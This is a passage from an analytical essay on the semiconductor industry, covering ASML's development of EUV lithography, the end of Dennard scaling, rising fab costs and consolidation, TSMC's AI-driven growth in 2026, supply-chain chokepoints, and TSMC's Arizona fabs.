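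Nikon and Canon's exclusion from the EUV LLC is one explanation for why they fell behind in EUV. The consortium's former head later wrote that the US refusal to license Japanese toolmakers had prevented real competition in EUV. The exclusion certainly denied them access to patents and to the laboratories' experience. Yet Nikon built EUV machines without the licence, and its efforts in 157 nm and electron-beam lithography both failed for reasons unrelated to US policy. ASML's success with immersion lithography probably mattered at least as much, because those sales paid for EUV during a decade in which EUV earned almost nothing, while Nikon was losing customers. Works in Progress argues that without the US programme Canon and Nikon would likely still dominate lithography, but ASML had already overtaken them with DUV machines.

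### Why customers paid their supplier

ASML shipped its first pre-production EUV machine to Samsung in 2010. With Nikon gone, chipmakers had nobody else to turn to if ASML slowed down. In July 2012 ASML (2012) offered its largest customers up to a quarter of its shares if they would also fund its research for five years. Three accepted:

| | Stake | Paid for shares | Research funding |
|---|---|---|---|
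| Intel | 15% | about €2.51 billion | €829 million |
| TSMC | 5% | €838 million | €276 million |
| Samsung | 3% | €503 million | €276 million |
| Total | 23% | €3.85 billion | €1.38 billion |

The scheme put much less money into EUV than these totals suggest. When Samsung joined, ASML said it would return all the proceeds from the shares to its other shareholders. Of Intel's research money, €553 million was for machines for 450 mm wafers, which the industry later shelved, and only €277 million was for EUV. Even if all of TSMC's and Samsung's research contributions had gone to EUV, it would have received about €830 million in total. ASML would not have given €3.85 billion to its shareholders if it had been short of cash, though VerWey and Works in Progress both describe the scheme as a way to raise cash it badly needed. Because that money went to shareholders, it also could not have paid for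 ASML's purchase of the light-source maker Cymer, contrary to what Works in Progress suggests.

Without EUV, the customers would need more and more DUV exposures for each layer, and TSMC's Shang-yi Chiang told ASML that the main worry was "the escalating wafer manufacturing cost". A machine that arrived a year earlier would save money for every chipmaker that used it. ASML would receive only part of that gain through the price, yet it carried most of the risk of failure, so on its own it had reason to invest less than its customers wanted. Intel also promised to order machines in advance, which reduced the risk that ASML would finish them and have no buyers.

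The shares probably served a different purpose, which was to return to the three companies some of the profit ASML would make from them as a monopolist if EUV succeeded. The shares gave them little control, since they carried no votes except in unusual circumstances. The companies did not get exclusive use of the machines either, because ASML promised to sell to every chipmaker without restriction. Other firms could therefore benefit without contributing, but the three expected to buy so many machines that paying was still worthwhile.

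TSMC also contributed engineers, who worked on the machines with ASML's staff from 2014. They aimed to process 500 wafers a day for a month. That averages only 21 an hour, a low target that reflected how often the machines broke down. The joint team redesigned the droplet generator so that droplets half the size gave as much light and left less tin on the collector. ASML could not easily have done this alone, because it had no fab where it could run thousands of customers' wafers.

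### Cymer, Zeiss and Trumpf

ASML treated its own suppliers much as its customers had treated it. Cymer, in San Diego, was developing the light source that the project depended on. ASML agreed to buy Cymer in October 2012 and completed the purchase in May 2013 for €1.95 billion, according to The Fab's *There Is No Plan B*, an unsigned online history.

Carl Zeiss SMT, a subsidiary of Zeiss, makes all the mirrors. In 2016, by the same account, ASML agreed to pay €1 billion for 24.9 percent of the subsidiary. It promised a further €760 million over six years for research and equipment, mainly for the larger mirrors of high-aperture machines. Without the deal, Zeiss would have had to build costly workshops to serve a single customer, and ASML would have depended on Zeiss to pay for them.

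The German company Trumpf supplies the carbon dioxide laser, which amplifies a small initial pulse about ten thousand times. ASML owns no part of Trumpf, although Trumpf's vice chairman, Peter Leibinger, has called the two a "virtually merged company". ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

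These three are the best known of about 5,100 suppliers. ASML itself makes only around 15 percent of an EUV machine, which has more than 100,000 parts and weighs about 180 tonnes. In contrast to its arrangement with Zeiss SMT, ASML wants most of its suppliers to earn no more than a quarter of their revenue from ASML, so that they can survive a slump in orders for chipmaking machines.

Japanese companies remained important suppliers for extreme ultraviolet lithography even though Nikon and Canon had stopped developing the machines. AGC and Hoya make the mask blanks, Lasertec makes the tools that inspect them, and JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu supply photoresists.

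### 2019 and the final count

In 2018 Samsung and TSMC decided that the machines were productive enough, and the first phone with EUV-made chips, Samsung's Galaxy Note10, went on sale in 2019. TSMC was using EUV in its 7-nm process by the end of that year. Chipmakers had 38 of ASML's main production model by mid-2019. None were in China, and the Dutch government had let the licence for the first sale there lapse.

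The first product made with EUV came in 2019, 33 years after Kinoshita showed his images and 22 years after the EUV LLC started. Moore's date of 2002 was 17 years too early. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's programme in 1997, had predicted volume production in 2006, and he admitted in 2019 that it was 13 years late. In the mid-2000s ASML, Nikon and Canon were still promising production machines by 2009. For at least a decade, people close to the project thought it was about five years from completion. Each group had solved the problem it considered hardest, first the mirrors and later the basic light source, but underestimated how long it would take to make the machine fast and reliable. Nine years passed between ASML's first delivery to Samsung and the first product.

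The price of a machine also rose. Toolmakers quoted $15 million to $20 million in 2001, and the machine that Samsung received in 2010 cost $120 million.

Nobody has published a full account of what the development cost. Works in Progress cites estimates of more than $20 billion across the industry by 2014, but the spending on record up to then is much smaller. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $1 billion on advanced lithography of all kinds, and Intel's first programme and the EUV LLC together cost nearly $500 million. Research funding from ASML's customers and the purchase of Cymer added a little over $4 billion. The remaining $14 billion or so would have to come from ASML's own research and from the trial runs, masks and resists that chipmakers and suppliers paid for. That is plausible, since ASML alone was spending more than $1 billion a year on research by 2015, but the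 estimate could easily be off by several billion. Even $10 billion would be 40 times the EUV LLC's original budget for having the technology ready by 2002.

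## 2003 to 2026: rising costs and fewer firms at the leading edge

At the start of the century, about 25 companies were competing to make the most advanced processors. By 2019, when chipmakers began production with EUV, three remained. In between, Dennard's method of making each generation faster without extra heat had stopped working, and every method that replaced it cost more.

### Why Dennard scaling failed

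Dennard's rules required voltages to fall in step with a transistor's dimensions. The obstacle was the threshold voltage, at which the transistor switches on. Some current still leaks through below the threshold, and the amount grows exponentially as the threshold comes down:

leakage at zero gate voltage ∝ 10^(−threshold voltage ÷ S)

S is the change in gate voltage that alters the current tenfold. It depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size, and at room temperature it cannot be less than 60 millivolts. In chips of the early 2000s it was closer to 90. With S at 90 millivolts, one generation of Dennard scaling (k = 1.4) would cut a threshold of 0.45 volts to 0.32 and multiply the leakage by about 27. Such increases mattered little in earlier generations because leakage started as a negligible part of a chip's power. By the 90-nm node, around 2004, it was a large part.

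Chipmakers therefore stopped lowering the threshold voltage. Transistors switch slowly unless the supply voltage is well above the threshold, so the supply voltage almost stopped falling too. It had dropped from 5 volts to about 1.2 volts, but in the twenty years since, it has fallen only to about 0.7 volts. Ten more generations of Dennard scaling would have reduced it to 0.04 volts.

A chip's switching power per unit area is proportional to density × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed. If voltage stays fixed, a generation that doubles density and cuts each transistor's capacitance by a factor of 1.4 raises power per unit area by a factor of 1.4, even at the same clock speed. Higher clock speeds would increase it further, so designers could no longer keep raising them. In May 2004, Intel cancelled the successor to its Pentium 4 and turned to dual-core processors.

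Only a different kind of switch could get S below 60 millivolts. US chipmakers set up the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative in 2005 to look for one, but Khan reports that by 2017 no one had found a successor to the silicon transistor.

### What replaced simple shrinking

Engineers could still bring S closer to its limit by giving the gate more control over the current. In a flat transistor, the gate lies on top of the channel, the path the current takes. Intel's 22-nm process of 2011 raised the channel into a fin, with the gate on three sides. In the newest design, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each of them. Samsung introduced these nanosheet transistors in 2022, and TSMC and Intel followed in 2025. Each change reduced leakage and allowed somewhat lower voltages, but required more manufacturing steps.

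Chipmakers are also moving power wiring to the back of the chip. Traditionally, the metal layers above the transistors have carried both signals and power, which compete for space. With back-side power delivery, the fab turns the wafer over, grinds away nearly all the silicon behind the transistors and brings power in from that side. Power then takes a shorter path through thicker wires, and signals have more room on the front. Intel sells processors made this way. TSMC plans to add its version, Super Power Rail, to its A14 generation in 2029, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

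Designers also began to put more silicon in one package. TSMC now makes packages of about 4,300 mm², five times the largest area a lithography tool can expose at once, and is developing versions of nine and 14 times that exposure area, according to Zhang Yaqi's Chinese transcript of TSMC's October 2026 call. The largest would cover about a sixth of the area of a 300 mm wafer. Much of the space goes to high-bandwidth memory. Processors had so many cores that the cores often had to wait for data, and a memory stack beside the processor can use thousands of short wires, compared with dozens for ordinary memory modules. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in July that tight packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth.

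### The growing research effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated how much more research each doubling had come to need. They started from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

They used Moore's law itself as the growth rate, which at one doubling every two years is a constant 35 percent a year. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of chipmakers and equipment makers by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired. That number grew by about 7 percent a year, doubling roughly every ten years, and by 2014 it was 18 times its level in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate from Moore's law had stayed the same, each researcher was contributing an eighteenth as much to it.

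In a blog post on the paper, Nintil objects that Intel dominates the spending figures and that the sample includes companies such as Broadcom and Analog Devices, which were not trying to make the densest chips. Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while that of its rival AMD rose only 2.4-fold, so the result may reflect declining efficiency at Intel rather than across the industry. Nintil tested this by counting only TSMC and the toolmakers, whose work is closest to purely shrinking transistors. Their spending grew about 15-fold from 1995 to 2015, or eightfold after adjusting for wages, which is more than 10 percent a year and faster than in the full sample. The choice of firms therefore does not explain the result, although these figures overstate the rise for the industry because TSMC took over some work from firms that had stopped making their own chips.

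Another objection is that constant exponential growth is strange to expect. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, responding to an earlier version of the paper, notes that after 25 doublings the next one adds 32 million times as much density as the first. If progress is measured in transistors added rather than percentage growth, each researcher in 2014 achieved more than 100,000 times as much as one in 1971. Nintil similarly suggests that steady progress from rising effort may be how science has always worked. These are good reasons not to conclude that researchers have become worse at their jobs. They matter less for the industry's finances, because a company that wants another doubling has to pay for it however economists measure productivity. Bloom and colleagues probably understate the increase in effort, since they assumed that the two-year pace had continued when density growth was slowing.

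### Testing Rock's law

The cost of factories rose as well. Rock's law states that the cost of a fab doubles every four years. Moore attributed it to Arthur Rock, a member of Intel's board, according to the blog Conversable Economist. A leading-edge fab cost about $100 million in 1987, so the law can be projected from there and compared with later fabs:

| | Fab | Approximate cost | Rock's law from 1987 |
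|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Intel Fab 32, Arizona (45 nm) | $3 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 2020 | TSMC Fab 18, Taiwan (5 nm) | $17 billion | $30 billion |
| 2026 | TSMC's latest plans for Arizona (2 nm and below) | up to $25 billion | $86 billion |

The last figure is an average. In July TSMC promised another $100 billion for Arizona, and Wei said it would probably pay for four or more fabs, some of them for packaging. Rock's law was nearly exact for the first twenty years, but its predictions have been much too high since. From 1987 to 2026 the cost of a fab doubled about every five years, or every six after adjusting for general inflation.

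Much of the increase in the price of a fab came from building larger ones. A 1987 fab that processed 120,000 wafers a year, each 150 mm across, cost roughly $5 for every square centimetre of silicon it could process annually. TSMC planned Fab 18 for more than a million 300 mm wafers a year, at about $24 per square centimetre. The price of a fab had risen about 170-fold, but the price per unit of capacity had risen only about fivefold. Chipmakers build on this scale partly to make full use of their machines. An EUV tool that exposes 125 wafers an hour can do about a million exposures a year, and a chipmaker whose fab needs only a tenth of them still has to buy the whole machine.

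### From about 25 firms to three

Higher fixed costs leave room for fewer producers. If firms share a market equally, then

number of firms that can break even = (revenue from a node × share left after running costs) ÷ fixed cost per firm

Suppose a node brings in $60 billion over its life, and half remains after materials, energy and labour. If developing the process and equipping a fab costs each firm $3 billion, ten firms can survive. At $10 billion only three can. Revenue from each node also grew over these years, but not fast enough to keep the number of firms from falling:

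| Node | First volume production | Firms that made it |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2001 | about 25 |
| 90 nm | 2003 | about 20 |
| 65 nm | 2005 | about 15 |
| 45/40 nm | 2007 | about 12 |
| 32/28 nm | 2010 | about 8 |
| 16/14 nm | 2014 | Intel, Samsung, TSMC, GlobalFoundries, UMC, SMIC |
| 10/7 nm | 2017 | Intel, Samsung, TSMC; later SMIC |
| 2-nm class | 2025 | Intel, Samsung, TSMC |

The early numbers are rough because industry counts differ on what qualifies as the same node and on how late a firm can reach it and still be included. China's SMIC, for instance, started 14-nm production about five years after Intel.

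Firms left the leading edge in different ways. Texas Instruments decided in 2007 to stop developing its own processes for digital chips after 45 nm and rely on foundries instead. In 2014, IBM agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chip factories.

GlobalFoundries itself left the leading edge four years later, in August 2018, when it indefinitely stopped work on its 7-nm process. The company had grown out of AMD's former fabs, belonged to an investment fund of the Abu Dhabi government, and had already installed EUV machines in New York State for the process. Its sales were about $6 billion that year, compared with TSMC's $34 billion, so the same development cost would have taken up more than five times as large a share of its sales. AMD, its most important customer for advanced chips, then placed all its 7-nm orders with TSMC. GlobalFoundries' exit thus increased TSMC's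 volume, which made it even harder for smaller firms to keep up.

Intel's trouble had a different cause. Its sales in 2018 were about twice TSMC's, and it spent several times as much on research. It had planned 10-nm processors for 2016 but did not make them in volume until 2019. Intel had tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area in one step. EUV was not ready, so it used multipatterning, and for years too few of the chips worked. TSMC took smaller steps, and orders from its many phone customers gave it plenty of wafers to learn from. A firm therefore needs volume to pay for a leading-edge process, but it can have enough money and still fail to make the process work.

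By 2025 Intel had a volume problem too. In July it told investors that it might abandon 14A, its next process, unless a large outside customer committed to it. Samsung can support its foundry with profits from memory chips. One newcomer trying to enter is Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory in Texas, which is already a customer of ASML, according to Euronext. In October, however, Wei said that TSMC was discussing the use of Terafab's capacity and that TSMC would have to run any factory they shared. That arrangement would add a fab but not a fourth firm that can develop its own process.

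### The leading edge at the end of 2026

TSMC has made 2-nm chips in volume since the last quarter of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, they made up 8 percent of its wafer revenue, compared with 33 percent for 3-nm chips and 28 percent for 5-nm chips, according to Zheng Xutong (2026). TSMC expects to more than double its yearly 2-nm capacity in 2027. It used to stop expanding a node once it reached its planned capacity, but it is now adding 3-nm fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan.

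The density gains have become small. TSMC's figures for a typical mixture of logic, memory and other circuits are:

| Step | Volume production of the new node | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nm to 3 nm (N3E) | late 2023 | × 1.3 |
| 3 nm to 2 nm (N2) | late 2025 | × 1.15 |
| 2 nm to A14 | planned for 2028 | × 1.2 |

These gains multiply to about 1.8 over the eight years from the start of 5-nm production in 2020, or one doubling every nine and a half years. On-chip memory accounts for a large part of this slow pace, since TSMC's standard memory cell did not shrink between 5 nm and N3E. A13, a variant of A14 due in 2029, prints the whole design at 97 percent of its length and width, which saves about 6 percent of the area (1 − 0.97²).

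The density of Nvidia's processors has increased faster than TSMC's averages. Rubin, made on a 3-nm process, is about twice as dense as Hopper, made on a process from the 5-nm family. Logic circuits, which fill much of an AI processor, still shrink more than memory does, and this may explain part of the gain. But Blackwell was already about a third denser than Hopper on nearly the same process, so some of the gain must come from better layout and choice of circuits, which Moore called "cleverness".

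Small density gains make it hard to lower the cost of a transistor. With A14, a transistor becomes cheaper only if the wafer costs less than 20 percent more than at 2 nm. Press reports put the price of a 3-nm wafer at around $20,000 and a 2-nm wafer at around $30,000. If so, buyers pay about 30 percent more per transistor at 2 nm (1.5 times the wafer price ÷ 1.15 times the density). TSMC has also been keeping more of the price as gross profit. It expects a gross margin of 65 to 67 percent for the last quarter of 2026, up from the 59 to 61 percent it forecast a year earlier (Webull, *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*). Manufacturing costs per transistor may therefore be flat while prices rise.

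Chipmakers disagree about when to adopt high-aperture EUV. Intel already uses it for some layers of its Panther Lake laptop processors, made in Oregon, according to Zhang Yaqi's report on ASML's second quarter. TSMC will wait until 2030, when Wei expects the machines to be mature and cheap enough to use. The arguments for waiting are the price and the smaller exposure area. A high-aperture machine exposes about 429 mm² at a time, half the usual area, so a die of Rubin's size would need two precisely joined exposures. TSMC plans to introduce larger masks in 2031, which could restore the full area. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* argues that the smaller area will slow adoption without preventing it, and that critics of the price overlook what the machines are worth to a chipmaker. TSMC's record with standard EUV tools gives it some reason not to hurry, since it can buy the same machine later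 while Intel deals with the early faults.

ASML cannot build enough of its standard EUV machines to meet demand. It can build about 65 in 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and plans 30 percent more for 2027 and possibly another 30 percent for 2028. That would bring output to about 85 machines in 2027 and possibly 110 in 2028, whereas all the world's chipmakers together had 38 of the main production model in mid-2019. Customers have booked nearly all of ASML's output through 2027, and ASML said in October that its planned output would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). TSMC told investors in July that it expected no bottleneck, but by October it acknowledged that equipment was scarce. ASML also plans to raise prices over TSMC's objections, according to Hsiao (2026), in *ASML signals pricing power and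 a two-year capacity sprint*.

### AI orders as the source of funds

During the 2010s, phone chip sales funded new nodes and made up about half of TSMC's revenue in 2019. Phone chips also suited a new process because small dies survive a high defect rate. With an average of one fatal defect for every 2 cm², a simple yield model predicts that 61 percent of 100 mm² phone chips will work, and 2 percent of 800 mm² AI processors. Phone makers therefore bought the first wafers while TSMC learned to reduce defects, and makers of large processors adopted the process later. Nvidia's Rubin processor still follows this pattern and uses a process one node behind the newest.

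TSMC now earns most of its revenue from "high-performance computing", a category that includes AI processors, but also network chips and the central processors of computers. In the third quarter of 2026, the category provided 68 percent of revenue, up from 57 percent a year earlier, while phones provided 21 percent. Total quarterly revenue rose over that year from about $33 billion to $46.7 billion, so high-performance computing accounted for around 95 percent of the growth.

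TSMC has put much of this income into new capacity. Its capital budget is $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026, up from $40 billion to $42 billion for 2025. The 2026 budget is about 35 percent of expected revenue, towards the lower end of the 30 to 50 percent that Conversable Economist gives as typical for the company. AI has allowed TSMC to increase its capital spending by about half without committing a much larger share of its revenue.

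Investors became less sure of this growth in the autumn. On 15 October, Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) and *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reported a higher sales forecast and record earnings. Taiwan's share index had its sixth-largest fall in points the same day, led by technology companies. AI shares kept falling in November.

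A lower share price does not directly reduce what TSMC can spend. Its operations brought in about twice as much cash in the third quarter as it invested, and it held $126 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover two years of investment at the current rate. The danger is that the big cloud companies, which buy from TSMC's customers, will find it harder to raise money and order fewer processors. If high-performance computing revenue fell by a third from its 2026 level, TSMC's total revenue would drop from about $176 billion to $137 billion. If it invested 35 percent of that, it would still spend $48 billion a year, more than in 2025.

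Other companies would be more exposed. Chipmakers buy most new machines to add capacity, so ASML's orders could collapse even if wafer sales only stopped growing. Intel and Samsung need new foundry customers, who are easiest to win while TSMC is sold out. A long slump could therefore leave fewer than three firms at the leading edge. It would affect the next node, A14, less than later ones because A14 is already well advanced in a process that takes five to seven years from the start of development to high-volume production.

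Wei has allowed for some exaggeration in the orders. He said in July that he believed what each customer told him about its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC sends its own staff to check whether data centres are being built and will have power. Wei expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but was unsure whether it would dip before then. In October, before most of the fall in share prices, analysts expected TSMC to invest about $75 billion in 2027.

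### Whether Moore's law still holds

In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared Moore's law dead while defending the high price of new graphics cards. The same month Intel's chief executive at the time, Pat Gelsinger, who was trying to win customers for Intel's fabs, said it was alive and well. They were talking about different quantities. Huang meant what a buyer gets for a given price, and Gelsinger meant the number of transistors in a package, which he expected to reach a trillion by 2030.

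| Measure | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per package (Nvidia) | 2022–2026 | × 4.2 | 1.9 years |
| Transistors per die (Nvidia) | 2022–2026 | × 2.1 | 3.7 years |
| Density of a typical chip (TSMC) | 2020–2028, planned | × 1.8 | 9.5 years |
| Transistors per dollar | since about 2012 | little or none | – |

By the first measure the law is on schedule, but half of the growth came from using two dies instead of one. This source of growth is also limited, because expanding packages from five exposure areas to 14 gives only one and a half more doublings, or three years of growth at the old pace.

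Moore originally defined his law in terms of the cost of each component, which favours Huang. Moore also mentioned joining separately packaged circuits into a larger system, but as an alternative to bigger chips. A package with twice as many dies, at the same cost per transistor, is only twice as much silicon. It can still be a much better computer because its parts are close together, and AI companies have been willing to pay for it. Until about 2012, a customer with a fixed budget could wait two years and get twice as many transistors. Since then, most of the increase has gone to customers who could spend more.

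## Why the supply chain is hard to copy, and what new fabs in allied countries show

Three firms make leading-edge processors, and some of the steps they depend on have even fewer suppliers. Economists often measure such concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which squares each supplier's percentage share of a market and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and five equal-sized firms score 5 × 20² = 2,000. US antitrust agencies regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

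### Concentration by step

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to the inputs behind AI:

| Step | Largest suppliers | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest of three firms, 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Design software | top three firms, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |

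Cloud computing scores 1,410 and the use of AI models about 1,150, so the markets closest to the public are the least concentrated. Akimitsu also repeats a figure of 92 percent for Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic production, but that figure comes from a 2021 source, before TSMC began production in Arizona.

The scores depend on how broadly one defines a market. ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines, but around 2021 Nikon still had 9 percent of the market for immersion DUV machines and 43 percent for dry machines using the same light, according to Ashley Lin, in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. Those shares give 8,362 and 5,098. Chipmaking equipment as a whole looks more competitive, with five firms sharing 70 percent of sales, but a fab cannot use an etching machine to deposit a film. Sorting by type of product reveals chokepoints that get much less attention than ASML. The first five shares below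 are Lin's, and the last comes from a 2022 investigation by Nikkei Asia:

| Product | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that coat wafers with resist and develop it | Screen and Tokyo Electron, Japan | 96% |
| Electron-beam lithography tools | JEOL and NuFlare, Japan | 91% |
| Plasma deposition tools | Applied Materials and Lam Research, US | 91% |
| Electrochemical coating tools | Applied Materials and Lam Research, US | 100% |
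| Wafer bonding and aligning tools | EV Group, Austria | 83% |
| Ultra-pure valves for gas cylinders | Rotarex, Luxembourg | about 80% |

Japanese firms also lead in photoresist, and Japan restricted exports of it to South Korea during a trade dispute in 2019. Chipmakers have relied on one Japanese company, Lasertec, to inspect EUV masks with EUV light. Nikkei Asia reported that Boston Consulting Group (BCG) counted at least 50 points in the chain where a single country or region supplies 65 percent or more.

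Such chokepoints threaten supply more than cost. If an input makes up 0.1 percent of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises that cost by 0.1 percent, but losing the input can stop production. Akimitsu gives the example of gallium, a metal that some chips need in tiny amounts. China produces about 99 percent of it and banned its export to the United States in 2024.

A high market share does not prove that a product is hard to make. Japanese firms have 88 percent of the market for machines that move wafers, but Lin notes that these are fairly simple and that five other countries make them too. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium ore, which is common, and other countries could refine it if they built the plants. Sometimes the obstacle is official approval. Executives told Nikkei Asia that a new maker of gas valves would need 10 to 20 years to pass every government's tests. Failed attempts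 by capable firms, such as Nikon's and Canon's attempts to make EUV machines, are better evidence of technical difficulty than market share.

### Small errors over a thousand steps

A leading-edge wafer goes through roughly 1,000 processing steps, and an error in any one of them can ruin a chip. If each step leaves a share s of the chips intact, and errors are independent, then

yield = s^1000

If making a chip takes 1,000 steps and each has a yield of 99.9 percent, 37 percent of the chips work. Raising the yield of each step to 99.99 percent increases that share to 90 percent. A newcomer cannot make up for a few weak steps by doing the rest well. If 990 steps run at 99.99 percent and the other ten at 95 percent, only 54 percent of the chips work.

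Yields are again lower for large AI processors than for phone chips. If the yields of 37 and 90 percent were for a 100 mm² phone chip, the yields for a die of Rubin's size would be 0.03 percent and 45 percent. A fab can therefore be good enough for making phone chips but nearly useless for making large AI processors.

The same arithmetic applies to suppliers, because impurities in their materials cause some of the defects. Nikkei Asia reports that advanced fabs need gases up to 99.9999 percent pure and silicon that is 99.9999999 percent pure. Even the plastic for valves and pipes has to meet special standards, and only two companies, Chemours of the US and Daikin of Japan, supplied one such plastic, called PFA, in 2022.

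### The learning curve

Fabs raise their yields mainly by making chips. Engineers trace defects back to the steps that caused them, and each batch of wafers gives them more to work with. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), Irwin and Klenow studied memory chips made between 1974 and 1992 and found that costs fell by about 20 percent each time cumulative output doubled. In a formula, with experience meaning cumulative output,

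unit cost ∝ experience^(−0.32)

because 2^(−0.32) is 0.8. A late entrant with a tenth of the leader's experience would therefore have costs 10^0.32, or 2.1, times as high.

Firms also learn from each other, as engineers change jobs and toolmakers pass on what they have seen elsewhere. Irwin and Klenow estimated that a firm learned three times as much from a chip of its own as from one made by another firm. Counting each of the other firm's chips as a third of a chip makes the handicap much smaller:

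| Entrant's cumulative output, compared with the leader's | Cost if firms learn only from their own output | Cost if they also learn from each other |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.25 times the leader's | 1.1 times |
| A tenth | 2.1 times | 1.3 times |
| A hundredth | 4.4 times | 1.4 times |

Irwin and Klenow also found that knowledge spread between countries as easily as within them, and that little of it carried over from one generation of memory chips to the next. A newcomer could therefore start a new generation almost level with the leaders, which helps explain how Japanese and then Korean firms caught up. Processors are less standardised than memory, and foundries guard their processes closely, so an entrant at 2 nm probably learns less from others than memory makers did.

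TSMC's prices are currently high enough that an entrant could have much higher production costs and still make a gross profit. TSMC's gross margin is about 66 percent, so it spends about 34 cents to make what it sells for a dollar. An entrant with costs 2.1 times as high would spend 71 cents, but one with costs 4.4 times as high would spend $1.50 and lose money on each sale. Any entrant would also have to pay for research, and TSMC has plenty of room to cut its prices if a rival becomes a threat.

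### Know-how, matched tools and supplier contracts

Much of what engineers learn is tacit knowledge that documents do not convey. Intel had this problem even when it copied its own fabs. Its Copy Exactly method required a new fab to match the old one down to details such as the length of pipes, because nobody could be sure which details affected the yield. A licence or a stolen recipe is worth much less without people who have run the process. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Saif Khan, 2021) lists the clustering of know-how, along with rising costs and economies of scale, among the reasons so few firms can make money at the leading edge.

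Chipmakers also adjust their machines, chemicals and recipes to work together. Two cleaning fluids can meet the same specification but leave different residues, so a fab that changes supplier has to test the new fluid together with the steps that follow. An entrant whose machines and materials are both unproven will often struggle to tell which caused a defect.

Customers face similar work when they change foundries. They have to learn the new foundry's technology, run test chips and prepare for production with the foundry. C. C. Wei said on TSMC's July 2026 call that this takes about five years.

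ASML has exclusive contracts with its core suppliers, so a competitor in lithography would need its own equivalent of Zeiss, ASML's optics supplier. Several executives told Nikkei Asia that even ASML would need at least five to ten years with a new optics partner to see initial results. A government could set aside a contract within its own borders, but the development work would still take years.

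### A leading edge that moves more slowly

The leading chipmakers keep developing new processes while an entrant copies today's best one. TSMC takes five to seven years to develop a new node, and a new one arrives about every three years. An entrant that started on the current node and took as long as TSMC would therefore finish about two nodes behind. To catch up, it has to aim at a node that does not exist yet, without experience of the earlier ones.

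A chipmaker two nodes behind used to have a quarter of the leader's transistor density. TSMC's two steps from 3 nm to A14 multiply density by only about 1.4. Newer nodes still reduce power use, and TSMC expects A14 to need 25 to 30 percent less power than its 2-nm process at the same speed. A buyer with cheap electricity and room for more chips could accept the lower density and higher power use of an older node. As Moore's law slows, late entrants can therefore make useful chips more easily, but reaching the leading edge does not become easier.

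### TSMC in Arizona

Three projects in the United States and Japan show how much of this difficulty remains when a firm can buy any tool it wants. TSMC's fabs near Phoenix, Arizona, are the simplest test, because the company already had the process, the suppliers and the customers, and only had to move them.

The US government has helped pay for the fabs through the CHIPS Act of 2022. The CHIPS Program Office awarded TSMC $6.6 billion in direct funding for three fabs, about a tenth of their expected cost of $65 billion. A tax credit of 25 percent, later raised to 35 percent, is probably worth more than the award. TSMC has since expanded its planned investment in Arizona from an original $12 billion to $265 billion. At a ceremony on 4 December 2026, President Trump said the figure was $365 billion, but TSMC told reporters that its figure had not changed, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks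 ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

Each process reaches Arizona years after it enters production in Taiwan:

| Process | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Arizona | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nm | 2022 | late 2024 | about 2 years |
| 3 nm | late 2022 | planned for the second half of 2027 | almost 5 years |
| 2 nm | late 2025 | planned by the end of the decade | 4 to 5 years |

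TSMC first promised the 4-nm fab for 2024. In 2023 it postponed the opening to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the machines, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. The fab started ahead of the revised date. The 3-nm fab slipped from 2026 to 2027 or 2028, and TechPowerUp quotes Mark Liu, TSMC's chairman at the time, saying that the choice of technology depended partly on US incentives. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the building was finished in 2025 but that the machines were not due to move in until the last quarter of 2026. Much of the gap therefore reflects TSMC's decisions about where to build first. It normally starts a process in Taiwan, close to the engineers who developed it.

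TSMC's first fab in Arizona works well. TSMC reports yields comparable to those in Taiwan. Outsiders cannot check this, but Chen writes that the fab now contributes to profits. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, according to GeekRadar. If these chips average 100 mm², they would require roughly 170,000 wafers, about a sixth of the yearly capacity TSMC planned for its large 5-nm fab in Taiwan. Arizona also makes chips for other customers, so its total output is higher.

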